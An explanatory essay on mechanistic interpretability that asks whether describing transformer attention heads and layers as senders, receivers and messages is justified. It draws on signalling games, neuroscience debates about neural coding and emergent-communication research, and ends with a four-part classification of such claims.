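# Senders, receivers and messages inside language models: do the labels track causal structure?

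## What do researchers mean when they say that parts of a model communicate?

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of it. Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained transformer's internal workings produce its predictions. Papers in this field often describe parts of a model as communicating, with heads that send and receive, channels with limited bandwidth, and signals that pass from an early layer to a late one. These words could mean anything from "these two weight matrices overlap" to "training shaped this part to inform that one". To tell which meaning an author intends, readers need to know what the parts are and how anything passes between them.

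### The parts of a transformer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each consisting of an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the total into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities.

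The usual description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A component is any part that can be studied separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. In the paper's terms, a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector there by one of its weight matrices, and "writes" when it adds its output. "Writer" and "reader", which are about the most neutral terms available, refer to the earlier and later of two components that might be connected.

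Let $x_0$ be the starting vector at some token position and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ everything that components have added there so far. What the next component finds at that position is

$$x = x_0 + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n$$

and nothing else. There is one wrinkle. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard size just before each component reads it, a step called normalisation. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains, researchers can fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights and treat the stream as a plain sum, but that is an approximation. The scaling factor still depends on everything in the stream at once.

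Attention layers contain many attention heads, which work in parallel, each adding its own output. Heads are the only components that carry anything from one token position to another. At each position a head computes a query from the stream there, and compares it with a key that it computes from the stream at each position up to and including the present one. The better the match, the more weight that position gets. The head then takes a value vector from every position, averages the values by those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that four weight matrices (for query, key, value and output) really act as two products:

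$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_{QK}\, x), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and softmax turns raw match scores into weights that sum to one. The QK matrix, $W_Q^T W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from there and the form in which it writes the result.

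MLP layers work within a single position. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a non-linear function and adds a fixed direction to the stream in proportion to the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads as gathering information across positions, and MLP layers as processing and enriching it where it arrives. The paper also notes that a head in layer 3 can read from earlier tokens only what their streams contain at that depth, so it may have to compute something that those streams will not contain until a few layers later.

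Elhage and colleagues had little success in understanding MLP layers, which make up two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Researchers now apply their picture of communication between parts to whole language models, but the detailed results that support it come from small models with only attention layers.

### From a sum to a channel

Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel because it "doesn't do any processing itself and all layers communicate through it". They treat the phrase as more than a figure of speech and draw some fairly exact consequences from it.

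Because what a layer writes stays in the sum, multiplying its output matrix by the input matrix of a later layer gives a single matrix that links the two directly, however many layers lie between. Researchers call the entries of this product virtual weights. If the product is close to zero, what the earlier layer writes hardly changes the later layer's input. The stream is also wide enough that two heads can easily write into subspaces (small sets of directions) that do not overlap, without interfering with each other. A typical head handles 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

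Even so, the stream has limited room. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, there are 100 times as many neurons as dimensions below that point and 100 times as many above it, and everything the lower neurons contribute to the upper ones has to fit through the stream. "Bandwidth" refers to this limited capacity. Elhage and colleagues also reported what they called hints that some components free up space. Certain neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract whatever direction they detect. The group described this as a kind of "memory management".

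If information stays in its subspace until something deletes it, a feature that appears in the stream at layer 5 should still be there at layer 10. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* later tested roughly this using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that re-expresses a model's activations (the numbers its components produce on a given input) as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researchers trained one dictionary on the stream at every layer together, and expected its entries to switch on at a token and stay on. Instead, an entry was often active at only one layer for a given token, though entries lasted over more layers in larger models. Every write is still in the sum, but these results don't fit well with the image of a message that waits in the stream, unaltered, until a later layer reads it.

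*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that, because of the additive structure, the output of any component can influence any component downstream, including ones many layers away. Researchers can draw the whole model as a graph with an edge for each such pair. A circuit is a sparse part of that graph, a few components and the links between them, which researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. Since nearly every component in the full graph has an edge to everything downstream of it, an edge alone is a poor reason to call a component a sender.

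### The induction pair

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case of one head feeding another, which is also one of the simplest. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", most readers would continue with "sat", and so do language models, partly because of this pair of heads.

The first is a previous-token head in an early layer. At the position of the first "sat", it attends to the token just before and copies a trace of "cat" into the stream. That position now holds both the token "sat" and the fact that "cat" preceded it. The second is the induction head, in a later layer. At the final "cat", it computes a query from the present token, and its keys come from the traces of preceding tokens. The best match is the position of "sat", because the trace there is "cat". The head therefore attends to "sat" and copies it,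 which raises the logit for "sat". For any tokens A and B, if B followed A earlier, the two heads together make B more likely when A appears again. Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right position.

A one-layer model cannot do this, because its heads have nothing from other heads to read. With two layers or more, one head can feed another in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call kinds of composition. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives them in plain words:

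- In Q-composition the earlier head's output enters the later head's query and alters what that head attends to from the present position.
- In K-composition it enters the later head's keys and alters how well each position matches a query. The induction pair works this way.
- In V-composition it enters the later head's values and alters what the later head carries, once it has attended somewhere.

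In V-composition, if one head moves information from position 1 to position 2 and the next moves it from 2 to 3, the pair amounts to a single head that moves it from 1 to 3. Elhage and colleagues call this a "virtual attention head". The pair doesn't amount to a single head in Q- or K-composition, in which the first head changes where the second one attends.

*Talking Heads* (2024) includes examples of Q- and V-composition from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. They come from a much-studied task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" back to the first. Its output enters the values of an inhibition head (V-composition). The inhibition head's output enters the queries of a mover head (Q-composition). The mover head then attends less to "John" and copies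 "Mary" to the output.

Elhage and colleagues point out that attention patterns alone give a misleading picture of the induction pair. The previous-token head's pattern shows only that it always attends to the previous token, but its contribution appears in the keys of another head in a later layer. The pair is also a slight simplification, even in their two-layer model. The original diagram showed the model's induction heads drawing on one first-layer head, because a bug in the code had hidden the others. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

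This circuit can also be built another way. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a version that uses Q-composition, in which the first-layer head attends from the current "cat" to the earlier "cat" and writes down the earlier one's position. The second head then uses that position in its query to find the token that came next. Both versions produce the same behaviour, but in the first the early head writes *which token came before this one*, at the position of "sat", and in the second it writes *where this token last appeared*, at the position of the final "cat". Knowing only that the model repeats sequences, and that an early head matters for it, is therefore not enough to tell what one head passes to the other.

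### Removing an output and swapping it

Researchers have two basic ways of checking a story like this, both of which interfere with the model while it runs.

Researchers ablate a component by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average, then see what changes. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers to test how far induction heads explain in-context learning. They used that term to mean that models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones. Researchers can also ablate a path between components and leave the components in place. Elhage and colleagues recorded every attention pattern in a first run, then reran the model with the patterns frozen, feeding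 heads the saved outputs of earlier runs so that only paths of a chosen length remained. They found that V-composition contributed very little in their two-layer model. The test did not measure Q- or K-composition, because the patterns were frozen.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. Suppose the second input begins "The dog sat on the mat". One could take the previous-token head's output at "sat" from that run and insert it into the run about the cat. If the account of the induction pair is right, the position of "sat" now carries a trace of "dog", the query for "cat" no longer matches it, and the induction head should attend elsewhere. Ablation tests whether the model needs the output at all. Patching can test whether it matters which output it was, and that is much closer to what people mean by a message.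 (Path patching confines the swap to the route from one chosen writer to one chosen reader.)

Why bother with interventions, if a reader's input is exactly the sum of earlier writes?

### Additive, but linear in what?

Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". In a linear function, the effects of separate changes add up, so a model that was linear in its earlier writes would be easy to predict. The computer scientist John Hewitt objects to the phrase in a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. The late stream is a sum of all earlier contributions, each with a weight of one. But if somebody adds a vector $v$ to the stream at an early layer, the late stream doesn't equal its old value plus $v$, or plus some simple function of $v$. It is still a sum, but most of its terms have changed. Every component after the addition reads a different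 input and gives a different output, because of the non-linear functions in the MLP layers, normalisation, and the material that heads bring in from other positions.

Hewitt extends the point to ordinary networks without residual connections, where each layer's output does replace the previous one. Their late activations are also a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest, so if such a sum counts as deep linearity, every network has it.

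The first half of this argument seems right, and it bears directly on talk of communication. The sum records what each writer contributed on one input. It doesn't show what the readers would have done if a writer had contributed something else, and "this head communicates with that one" is surely a claim about that. The second half goes a bit too fast. In an ordinary network, an early layer can affect a late one only through all the layers between, whereas a residual connection also gives it a direct route. That is a real difference between architectures, and it makes the channel picture possible. Hewitt himself allows that additive updates are interesting and that training may favour functions that exploit them. That could be why steering, the practice of adding a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour, works as well as it does. He asks only that such methods be justified by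 their results rather than by the architecture.

An attention-only model's logits do become a linear function of its tokens if we freeze its attention patterns and ignore normalisation. But freezing the patterns hides Q- and K-composition, including the link that makes the induction pair work.

### A channel or a draft?

The communication picture competes with an older view, in which the stream is a prediction that each layer refines. The main support for this older view comes from the logit lens, a technique introduced by Nostalgebraist, a writer on the LessWrong forum. The technique applies the unembedding matrix, which is meant for the final stream, to the stream at a middle layer to find the highest-scoring tokens. These often look like sensible early guesses at the final answer. On the older view, a component adjusts the prediction, and no later component has to use its output.

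Elhage and colleagues thought their own approach exploited the same structure, but they decided that the residual stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". They preferred to study what each component had written to it. Hewitt's objection also applies to the logit lens. Treating a middle layer a priori as an early version of the last one would require a linear relation between them, and there is none.

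The two pictures are compatible, and which one fits depends on the component. When the previous-token head writes a trace of "cat" at the position of "sat", the trace has no obvious benefit for predicting what follows "sat". It becomes useful about six tokens later, which the draft picture doesn't explain well. The draft picture is a better fit for a head in a one-layer model without an MLP layer, because only the unembedding comes after that head and it would be strange to call it a sender. Large models presumably contain many components that both pass information to later components and contribute directly to the prediction.

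### The words

Researchers now usually treat the channel picture as a premise. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing what a model knows, describes the field as having "coalesced around a particular interpretation of the Transformer architecture". Researchers apply the communicative labels that came with this interpretation to three different things, and do not always distinguish them.

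Some of these words refer to the medium. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls the residual stream "the unique channel through which components communicate across layers and positions". If "communicate" here means only "affect one another", the claim follows from the design and needs no experiment. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the stream to "a wide radio band" with room for millions of channels that hardly interfere. A channel in this sense is much narrower than the stream, and the claim that channels hardly interfere could be false. *Talking Heads* also uses the narrow sense, for a subspace of a few dimensions that certain heads write to and later heads read from.

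Other labels name the endpoints, such as "sender", "receiver", "mover" and "broadcaster". *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of models that write out long reasoning before they answer, uses "receiver heads" for "attention heads that narrow attention toward specific sentences". This definition describes an attention pattern and doesn't mention a sender. "Mover" is based instead on the head's effect on the output, though it sounds like a related term. *Talking Heads* states, "Whatever a mover head attends to will be promoted as the next token prediction".

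Researchers call what passes between the endpoints a signal or a message. In a tutorial that redraws the attention head as a small network, McCormick (2025) describes the head as reading from the stream to "project and append a new pattern and message" for each token. The pattern is used for matching, and the message is the vector added elsewhere if the match is good. Any vector in that role counts as a message, whether or not it represents anything.

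One can also describe this arrangement without using words for communication. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, considers the case where the stream is wide enough for every layer to write only into entries that are still zero. Such a transformer "resembles a straight-line program", in which each step sets some variables once and later steps can use them. Programmers ordinarily say that line 9 uses a variable set on line 3, not that line 3 tells line 9 its value.

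*Talking Heads* says, "An inhibition head tells a mover head to avoid attending to certain tokens". At a minimum, this means that the first head's output changes what the second one does. But a head that wrote one large, constant, irrelevant vector into the stream would also do that, because normalisation would then shrink everything else the mover head reads, and nobody would call that telling. The inhibition head seems different because what it writes relates to which name occurred twice, and the mover head attends less to that name in particular. Perhaps "tells" also implies that training fitted the two heads to each other, in which case the first could tell the second something false. What would one have to show about heads A and B, beyond the fact that A's output changes B's, to establish that A tells B something?

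## What makes something a sender, a receiver or a message?

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which founded information theory, sets about the lowest standard there is. A channel in Shannon's sense is a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, and the probability of each output given each input. Shannon left out what messages mean, as irrelevant to the engineer's problem. If $S$ is what goes in and $M$ is what comes out, each use of the channel carries on average

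$$I(S;M) = \sum_{s,m} P(s,m)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s\mid m)}{P(s)}$$

bits. This quantity, the mutual information, is zero if $M$ is statistically independent of $S$ and positive otherwise.

In a transformer, almost any two components pass this test on a varied set of prompts. Two attention heads in the same layer can't affect each other, but if both respond to the token "cat", each one's output carries information about the other's. The measure is also symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish sender from receiver. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation". They point out that on a purely informational view, causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. They think this view suits some kinds of research,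 but it doesn't help determine whether one head sends a message to another.

### A game with four urns

David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), asked how signals could acquire a meaning if nobody had agreed on one beforehand. He imagined a game between a sender, who can see the state of the world, and a receiver, who can't see it but has to act. Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), showed that signals can acquire meaning through simple trial and error, even if the players aren't clever. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, sets out the smallest version of the game, with two equally likely states ($s_0$ and $s_1$), two messages ($m_0$ and $m_1$) and two acts ($a_0$ and $a_1$). Both players get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise.

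The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls marked with messages. The receiver has an urn for each message, containing balls marked with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the message marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that message and performs the act marked on it. If they succeed, each player returns the ball to its urn and adds another like it.

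At first the messages carry no information, and the players succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the state is $s_0$, the sender happens to draw $m_0$ and the receiver happens to draw $a_0$. The sender's $s_0$ urn now has two $m_0$ balls and one $m_1$ ball. The probability of $s_0$ given $m_0$ has gone from 1/2 to 4/7. The information in a single message about the state is

$$\sum_i P(s_i \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s_i \mid m)}{P(s_i)}$$

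which for $m_0$ now comes to about 0.015 bits. The players' chance of success has gone from 50% to about 51%.

Suppose that after many rounds the $s_0$ urn holds nine $m_0$ balls for every $m_1$ ball, and the other three urns are just as lopsided in the matching directions. Each message then carries $0.9 \log_2 1.8 + 0.1 \log_2 0.2 \approx 0.53$ bits about the state, and the players succeed 82% of the time. In the limit, each message carries exactly one bit and the players never fail. Lewis called this limiting case a signalling system. There are two such systems, because $m_0$ could instead have become paired with $s_1$, and which one the players reach depends only on chance in the early draws.

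If the receiver ignores the message when it draws its acts, and the sender's urns are still at nine to one, each message still carries 0.53 bits about the state. But it carries zero bits about the act, and the players succeed only half the time. Freeborn tracks information about both states and acts for this sort of reason.

A sender paired with a deaf receiver would almost certainly still develop lopsided urns. Half of its messages earn a reward regardless of which message it sends, so each urn grows in favour of whichever balls happened to be drawn early, and settles at an arbitrary proportion. If one urn settled at 70% $m_0$ and the other at 35%, the messages would, by accident, permanently carry about 0.09 bits about the state. So even a system that learns from reward can develop a stable correlation between states and messages that benefits neither sender nor receiver.

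Even the nine-to-one sender with a matching receiver sends $m_0$ in state $s_1$ one time in ten. The receiver will then probably perform $a_0$, and both players will lose. It's natural to call this message false. Mutual information doesn't distinguish false messages from true ones, because it depends only on how often each message occurs with each state. Calling the message false makes sense only because the two players have come to rely on $m_0$ for one purpose, and this time it failed.

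Much of Freeborn's paper is about signalling with several senders. Suppose a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender reports dress or suit, another reports red or blue, and the receiver has to name the outfit. Each message carries one bit about the outfit. But the standard receiver has an urn for each *pair* of messages, so it never learns what either message means alone. If one message goes missing, the receiver can't use the other. Freeborn proposes a receiver that learns from each message separately, which he says could be interpreted as a simple feedforward network. In a transformer, a component reads the sum of what many earlier components wrote. Knowing how much information one of them supplied isn't enough to tell whether the reading component can use it without the rest.

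### Which parts can be senders and receivers?

Ronald Planer and Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender–Receiver Coordination* (2021), treat Lewis's game as a minimal model of communication in general, including signalling inside an organism. A sender follows a rule that maps states to messages, and a receiver follows a rule that maps messages to acts. The arrangement counts as communication because evolution, learning or choice has fitted the two rules to each other through the consequences of the acts. Neither party has to understand anything.

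Signalling depends partly on common interest between sender and receiver. If a receiver did better by ignoring a sender, it would presumably learn to do so, and the sender's rule would then serve no purpose. Animals of different species often have conflicting interests, so signals between them need explaining. Two cells in the same body mostly live or die together, so signals between them are easier to explain in this respect.

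Internal signalling is also harder to account for because someone has to specify what the senders and receivers are. In *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain* (2012), the philosopher Rosa Cao sets two requirements for a genuine receiver. (Teleosemantic theories say that a signal has its meaning because of the job that selection or learning gave it.) A receiver must be able to use the signals to obtain rewards from its environment, and it must have some flexibility in how it responds to a given signal. Cao concludes that single neurons meet these requirements weakly at best. They have little or no access to meaningful information about the world outside the body, even if an experimenter can learn a lot about the world from their firing. The organism is the receiver of that sort of information, and any set of neurons makes only a small contribution to it. In *Signaling in the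 Brain* (2014), she adds that neurons aren't even the obvious units. Synapses fit the sender-receiver picture more cleanly in some ways, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may signal too.

Cao wasn't writing about transformers, but an attention head meets her requirements poorly. Its weights are fixed after training, so its output follows from whatever is in the residual stream. It still has a little flexibility, since its response to one writer's output depends on the rest of the stream. But it has no rewards of its own, because the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, measures the whole model's predictions. One could reply that Cao's standard is for signals about the outside world, and that a head which passes on "the token before this one was 'cat'" conveys only something about the prompt. I think this reply works for the induction pair, but much less well when a researcher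 says that one head informs another that a statement is true or that a user is angry.

Her point about units applies directly to attention heads. A head is a unit because engineers divided the attention layer that way, but training may not have divided the work along the same lines. Two heads might share one job, or one head might do several.

### Information for whom?

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette (2018) argued that his colleagues make a mistake similar to one that is easy to make with Shannon's measure. They say that neurons "encode" a stimulus because the firing varies with it in an experiment. The experimenter can see this correlation because they know what the stimulus was, but the animal has only the firing. Brette also argued that such a code typically depends on details of the experiment that the firing doesn't carry, and that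 the metaphor treats the brain as a linear sequence of transformations when it is full of loops.

Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, answered the 27 commentaries that the journal published on his article. One example in this exchange is the heart, whose cells fire faster when a person runs faster, so their firing rate carries information about running speed. Schultz and Gava, who defended neural coding, said that claiming these cells encode running speed wouldn't count as a reasonable coding analysis. But they had defined neural codes as the rules by which events in the world map onto neural activity, and Brette replied that this definition doesn't explain what is wrong with the heart example. The obvious explanation is that nothing in the body uses the heart's rhythm to find out how fast the legs are going, which is a fact about receivers.

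Mammals locate high-pitched sounds mostly by the difference in loudness between the ears. For several decades, the accepted view was that neurons in the lateral superior olive, part of the brainstem, encode this difference in their firing rates. Brette reports a 2018 finding by Franken and colleagues that experimenters had been recording from the wrong cells. The neurons with the textbook response were local interneurons. Experimenters had missed the principal neurons, which project to other areas, because they fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side. Researchers had taken a correlation between firing rate and loudness difference for a message without checking that the cells they recorded projected to other areas.

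De-Wit and colleagues agreed with much of this and proposed a milder version, in which the question is what the brain, rather than the experimenter, could decode from the activity. Brette objected that decoding means turning a signal back into the original message, and the brain doesn't turn its own firing back into stimulus parameters. Mirski and Bickhard agreed with Brette and added that an encoding always needs an interpreter who already knows what it stands for, which leads to an endless series of interpreters.

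I don't think the regress threatens the sender-receiver account, though Brette is right about the word "decode". The receiver in the urn game draws from an urn and acts, and it succeeds when its acts suit the states. It doesn't translate $m_0$ back into "$s_0$", or know that there are states at all. Similarly, an induction head only has to attend to the right position.

Other commentators defended the metaphor as useful. Garson argued that Edgar Adrian, the pioneer of nerve recording, needed it to ask how firing relates to stimuli and what the firing is for. Brette answered that meteorologists study how rain relates to air pressure without mentioning codes, although he granted that the question of purpose matters. Gallistel argued that an insect that steers by the sun must subtract one angle from another, and so must have neural symbols for the angles. In Brette's view, this shows only that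 the insect behaves *as if* it subtracted them. Interpretability researchers also risk mistaking as-if behavior for a mechanism if they work out how a model ought to solve a task and then look for attention heads to fill the roles.

Barack and Jaegle objected that one-way links between pairs of elements can together form a system with loops. Brette replied with the example of three gears, each meshed with the other two. Any two of them would turn, but all three together are stuck, and studying them in pairs won't reveal why.

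He also describes a car park with ten spaces for twelve employees. Those who arrive early find a space, and an experiment would confirm that arriving early is the cause, because any one employee who came earlier would get a space. The boss concludes that everybody should come earlier, which would not help because there would still be only ten spaces. Interventions such as ablation and patching can likewise give a correct result about one part and still mislead people about how the system works.

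Brette says that the coding metaphor is a "bureaucratic model of the brain", in which officials fill in forms and pass them along a chain of command. Reading a form doesn't change it, and the timing doesn't matter. He thinks this is hopeless as an account of a brain, but it is a fair description of a transformer processing a prompt. The layers run in a fixed order, and a head reads from the residual stream without changing what is there. (There is a loop when the model generates text, since each new token becomes part of the next input.) Brette accepts talk of communication for the optic nerve because it is a bottleneck with a mainly one-way flow, and the residual stream is a bottleneck too. So his complaint about loops mostly doesn't apply here, but his complaint about the observer does, because a researcher who trains a classifier on a head's output learns only what the researcher can extract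 from it.

One of the replies, *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), extended the criticism to artificial intelligence, arguing that coding is an insufficient guide for building a system that pursues goals in a complex, changing environment. That may well be true, but someone could build a network without thinking about codes and later find that training had produced them.

### Agents that talk and don't listen

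In multi-agent reinforcement learning, it's clear who the sender and receiver are, because researchers train separate networks that act in a shared environment and can send each other messages. Ryan Lowe and colleagues, in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), had such agents play simple two-player games with a communication channel. In one scenario the agents seemed to communicate, because their messages predicted their own next actions, but the messages had no effect on the other player.

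A network that computes its message and its action from the same internal activations tends to produce messages that correlate with its actions, whether or not a receiver uses them. The deaf receiver in the urn game is a similar case.

Lowe and colleagues therefore separated two conditions. An agent shows positive signalling if its message $m$ is statistically dependent on its observation $o$ or its action $a$. An agent shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour:

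$$\|\pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m)\|_\tau > 0$$

Here $\pi$ is the listener's policy, $\mathbf{0}$ is an empty message made of zeros, and the bars measure how far apart the resulting courses of action are. In the terms of the previous section, we test for signalling by looking for a correlation in the writer's output, and for listening by ablating that output and observing the effect on the reader. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, agrees and reports that, of the available measures, only high causal influence of messages on the receiver's actions is both necessary and sufficient for listening.

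But an agent that took the same action on every non-zero message, whatever it contained, would count as listening in this sense. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version that concerns sensitivity. By the weaker definition, the mover head would also be listening to the imaginary head from the previous section, which writes one large constant vector.

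*Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, counts an agent as listening if it actively processes a message and then disregards it, so listening need not change behaviour. This fits ordinary usage, since people do listen to advice and reject it, but it is hard to apply to a component of a transformer. Every head "processes" whatever earlier components wrote at the positions it can reach. Without a further test for active processing, nearly every component would count as a listener.

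### Information, use and error

Jacqueline Harding's "Operationalizing representation in natural language processing" (2023) proposes three conditions for saying that activations in a language model represent a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025), which compares her account with its own, states the first two almost formally: the activations must carry information about the property, and the system must use *that information* to perform its task. Harding's third condition is that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

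Researchers usually test whether activations carry information about a property by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict the property from the activations alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes predicted from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

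Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the probe itself could be working out the board. If the activations recorded only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and derive the board from the moves. This is one reason researchers prefer simple probes. Baker and colleagues distinguish useful information from information in a usable format. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Researchers debate what format counts as usable for a brain. For an attention head, the design gives a partial answer, because the head's queries, keys and values are linear functions of the (rescaled) residual stream. If a linear probe can't find a property in the stream, a single head can't read it off directly either.

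To test for use, researchers change the activations and see what the model does. In Goldstein and Levinstein's simplified example, a probe relies on one number, which is 1 if a square holds a black piece, 0 if it is empty and −1 if it holds a white piece. A researcher sets the number to −1. If the model then predicts moves that would be legal with a white piece on that square, it was using the number to keep track of the square. It is much less informative if the model just gets worse at Othello, since almost any damage could cause that.

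Misrepresentation is the hardest of Harding's conditions to test, and probes don't help much with it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who reaches left for things on the right because they are wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes. It's natural to say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are, but their internal states carry exactly as much information about location as anybody else's. Finding the error requires looking at what the rest of the system does with those states.

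Editing the Othello number produces a kind of error, since the model then behaves as though the board were different. This shows that later parts of the model act on the number, but not that the component that normally writes it ever writes a wrong value. Better evidence would be ordinary prompts on which the component writes the wrong value without intervention and the model makes the mistake we would expect from that value. An experimenter could then correct the value by hand and check that the mistake goes away.

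*Representation in large language models* leaves out Harding's misrepresentation condition. Harding includes it because she holds that representation should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. The paper argues that neither explains anything by itself, so misrepresentation needn't be part of a test for representation. This seems reasonable if the question is only whether an activation represents something, but on whether one component *informs* another, I side with Harding, because something can inform only if it can also be wrong.

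### Four claims

These authors disagree about a good deal, but between them they distinguish things that a phrase like "head A sends a signal to head B" conflates. None of them uses the following classification, which is this reference's own.

1. Connection: the directions in which A writes overlap the directions from which B reads, so that A could affect B. One can examine this in the weights without running the model.
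2. Influence: changing what A writes changes what B does, on a stated set of inputs. This is roughly the positive listening of Lowe and colleagues.
3. Content: what A writes varies with some stated property, and B's response depends on A's output for that reason. If A writes what it would have written had the property been different, B should respond as it would have in that case. Harding's conditions of information and use belong here.
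4. Function: training shaped A and B together because the exchange improved the model's performance. Only on this claim can A's output be false, as opposed to unusual.

A correlation between A's output and B's isn't enough to establish any of these claims, as the example of the two heads in the same layer shows. Nor does each claim just add a condition to the one before it. A can influence B through a component between them, even if A's output doesn't overlap with B's input. An exchange that matters only in rare cases can have a function even if a researcher's test inputs reveal no influence. And an engineer could insert a hand-made head into a trained model and give the head content without any function that came from training.

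In the induction pair, inspecting the weights can show that the previous-token head writes to a subspace that the induction head reads to compute its keys. Ablating the previous-token head and measuring the change in the induction head's attention tests whether the first head influences the second. Patching in a trace of "dog" tests what information passes between them. None of these methods tests whether the first head developed during training because it helped the second.

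### Does one shared loss make senders and receivers?

In the urn game, the players adjust to each other through their shared rewards. Language models learn by gradient descent, which changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss on the latest batch of text. Does that count as the mutual adjustment that Planer and Godfrey-Smith ask for?

There is a good argument that it does. Suppose an earlier component has activation $a$ and writes $w = Ua$, and a later one reads $q = Vw$. (This leaves out normalisation and everything else in the stream.) Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $q$. Then

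$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U} = V^T \delta\, a^T, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial V} = \delta\,(Ua)^T$$

The writer's and reader's updates each contain the other's weights. If the reader's weights $V$ are zero, the writer gets no update through this route, and the same holds for the reader if the writer's weights $U$ are zero. The two components therefore adjust to each other more closely than the players with urns, who learn only whether they won.

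The pair also has the other features of the game. The writer and reader are trained on the same loss, so they have a perfectly common interest. The signal is arbitrary, because the pair could use a different direction in the stream just as well if both changed together and no other component relied on the old one. The random starting weights determine which direction the pair uses, as the first few draws determine the signal in the game. Merker, another of Brette's commentators, reserves the word "code" for correspondences that are arbitrary in this way, and by that standard the pair has a code. Goldstein and Levinstein also hold that training language models satisfies the requirement, common to teleosemantic theories, that representations come from a process of selection.

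Their claim is about language models as a whole, though, and a communicative label is usually about one component and another. A writer's output goes to every later component that can read it, and also to the unembedding, so the full gradient for the writer is a sum over all these readers:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U} = \sum_i V_i^T \delta_i\, a^T$$

A particular reader might have contributed almost nothing to this sum during training. The writer might have formed because its output directly improved the prediction, and the reader might have come to use that output later. The reader would then have adapted to the writer, but not vice versa. Similarly, a burglar can learn to use the lights in people's windows, though nobody turned them on to inform burglars. Evidence about the specific writer and reader is therefore needed to claim that training shaped them for each other.

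Another objection is that gradient descent has no separate parties to coordinate, because one procedure sets all the weights. I don't find this very persuasive. Evolution shaped both the gland that releases a hormone and the organ that responds to it, and biologists still call the hormone a signal. The game does require the sender to have access to something the receiver lacks.

That requirement separates two kinds of case in a transformer. The induction head depends on an earlier component, because the token "sat" by itself doesn't show what came before it. But when two MLP layers work one after the other at the same position, everything the first one read is still in the sum when the second one reads it. The first layer has contributed a computation, perhaps a hard one, but no information from elsewhere. "Intermediate result" seems a better name for its output than "message", even if training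 fitted the two layers to each other.

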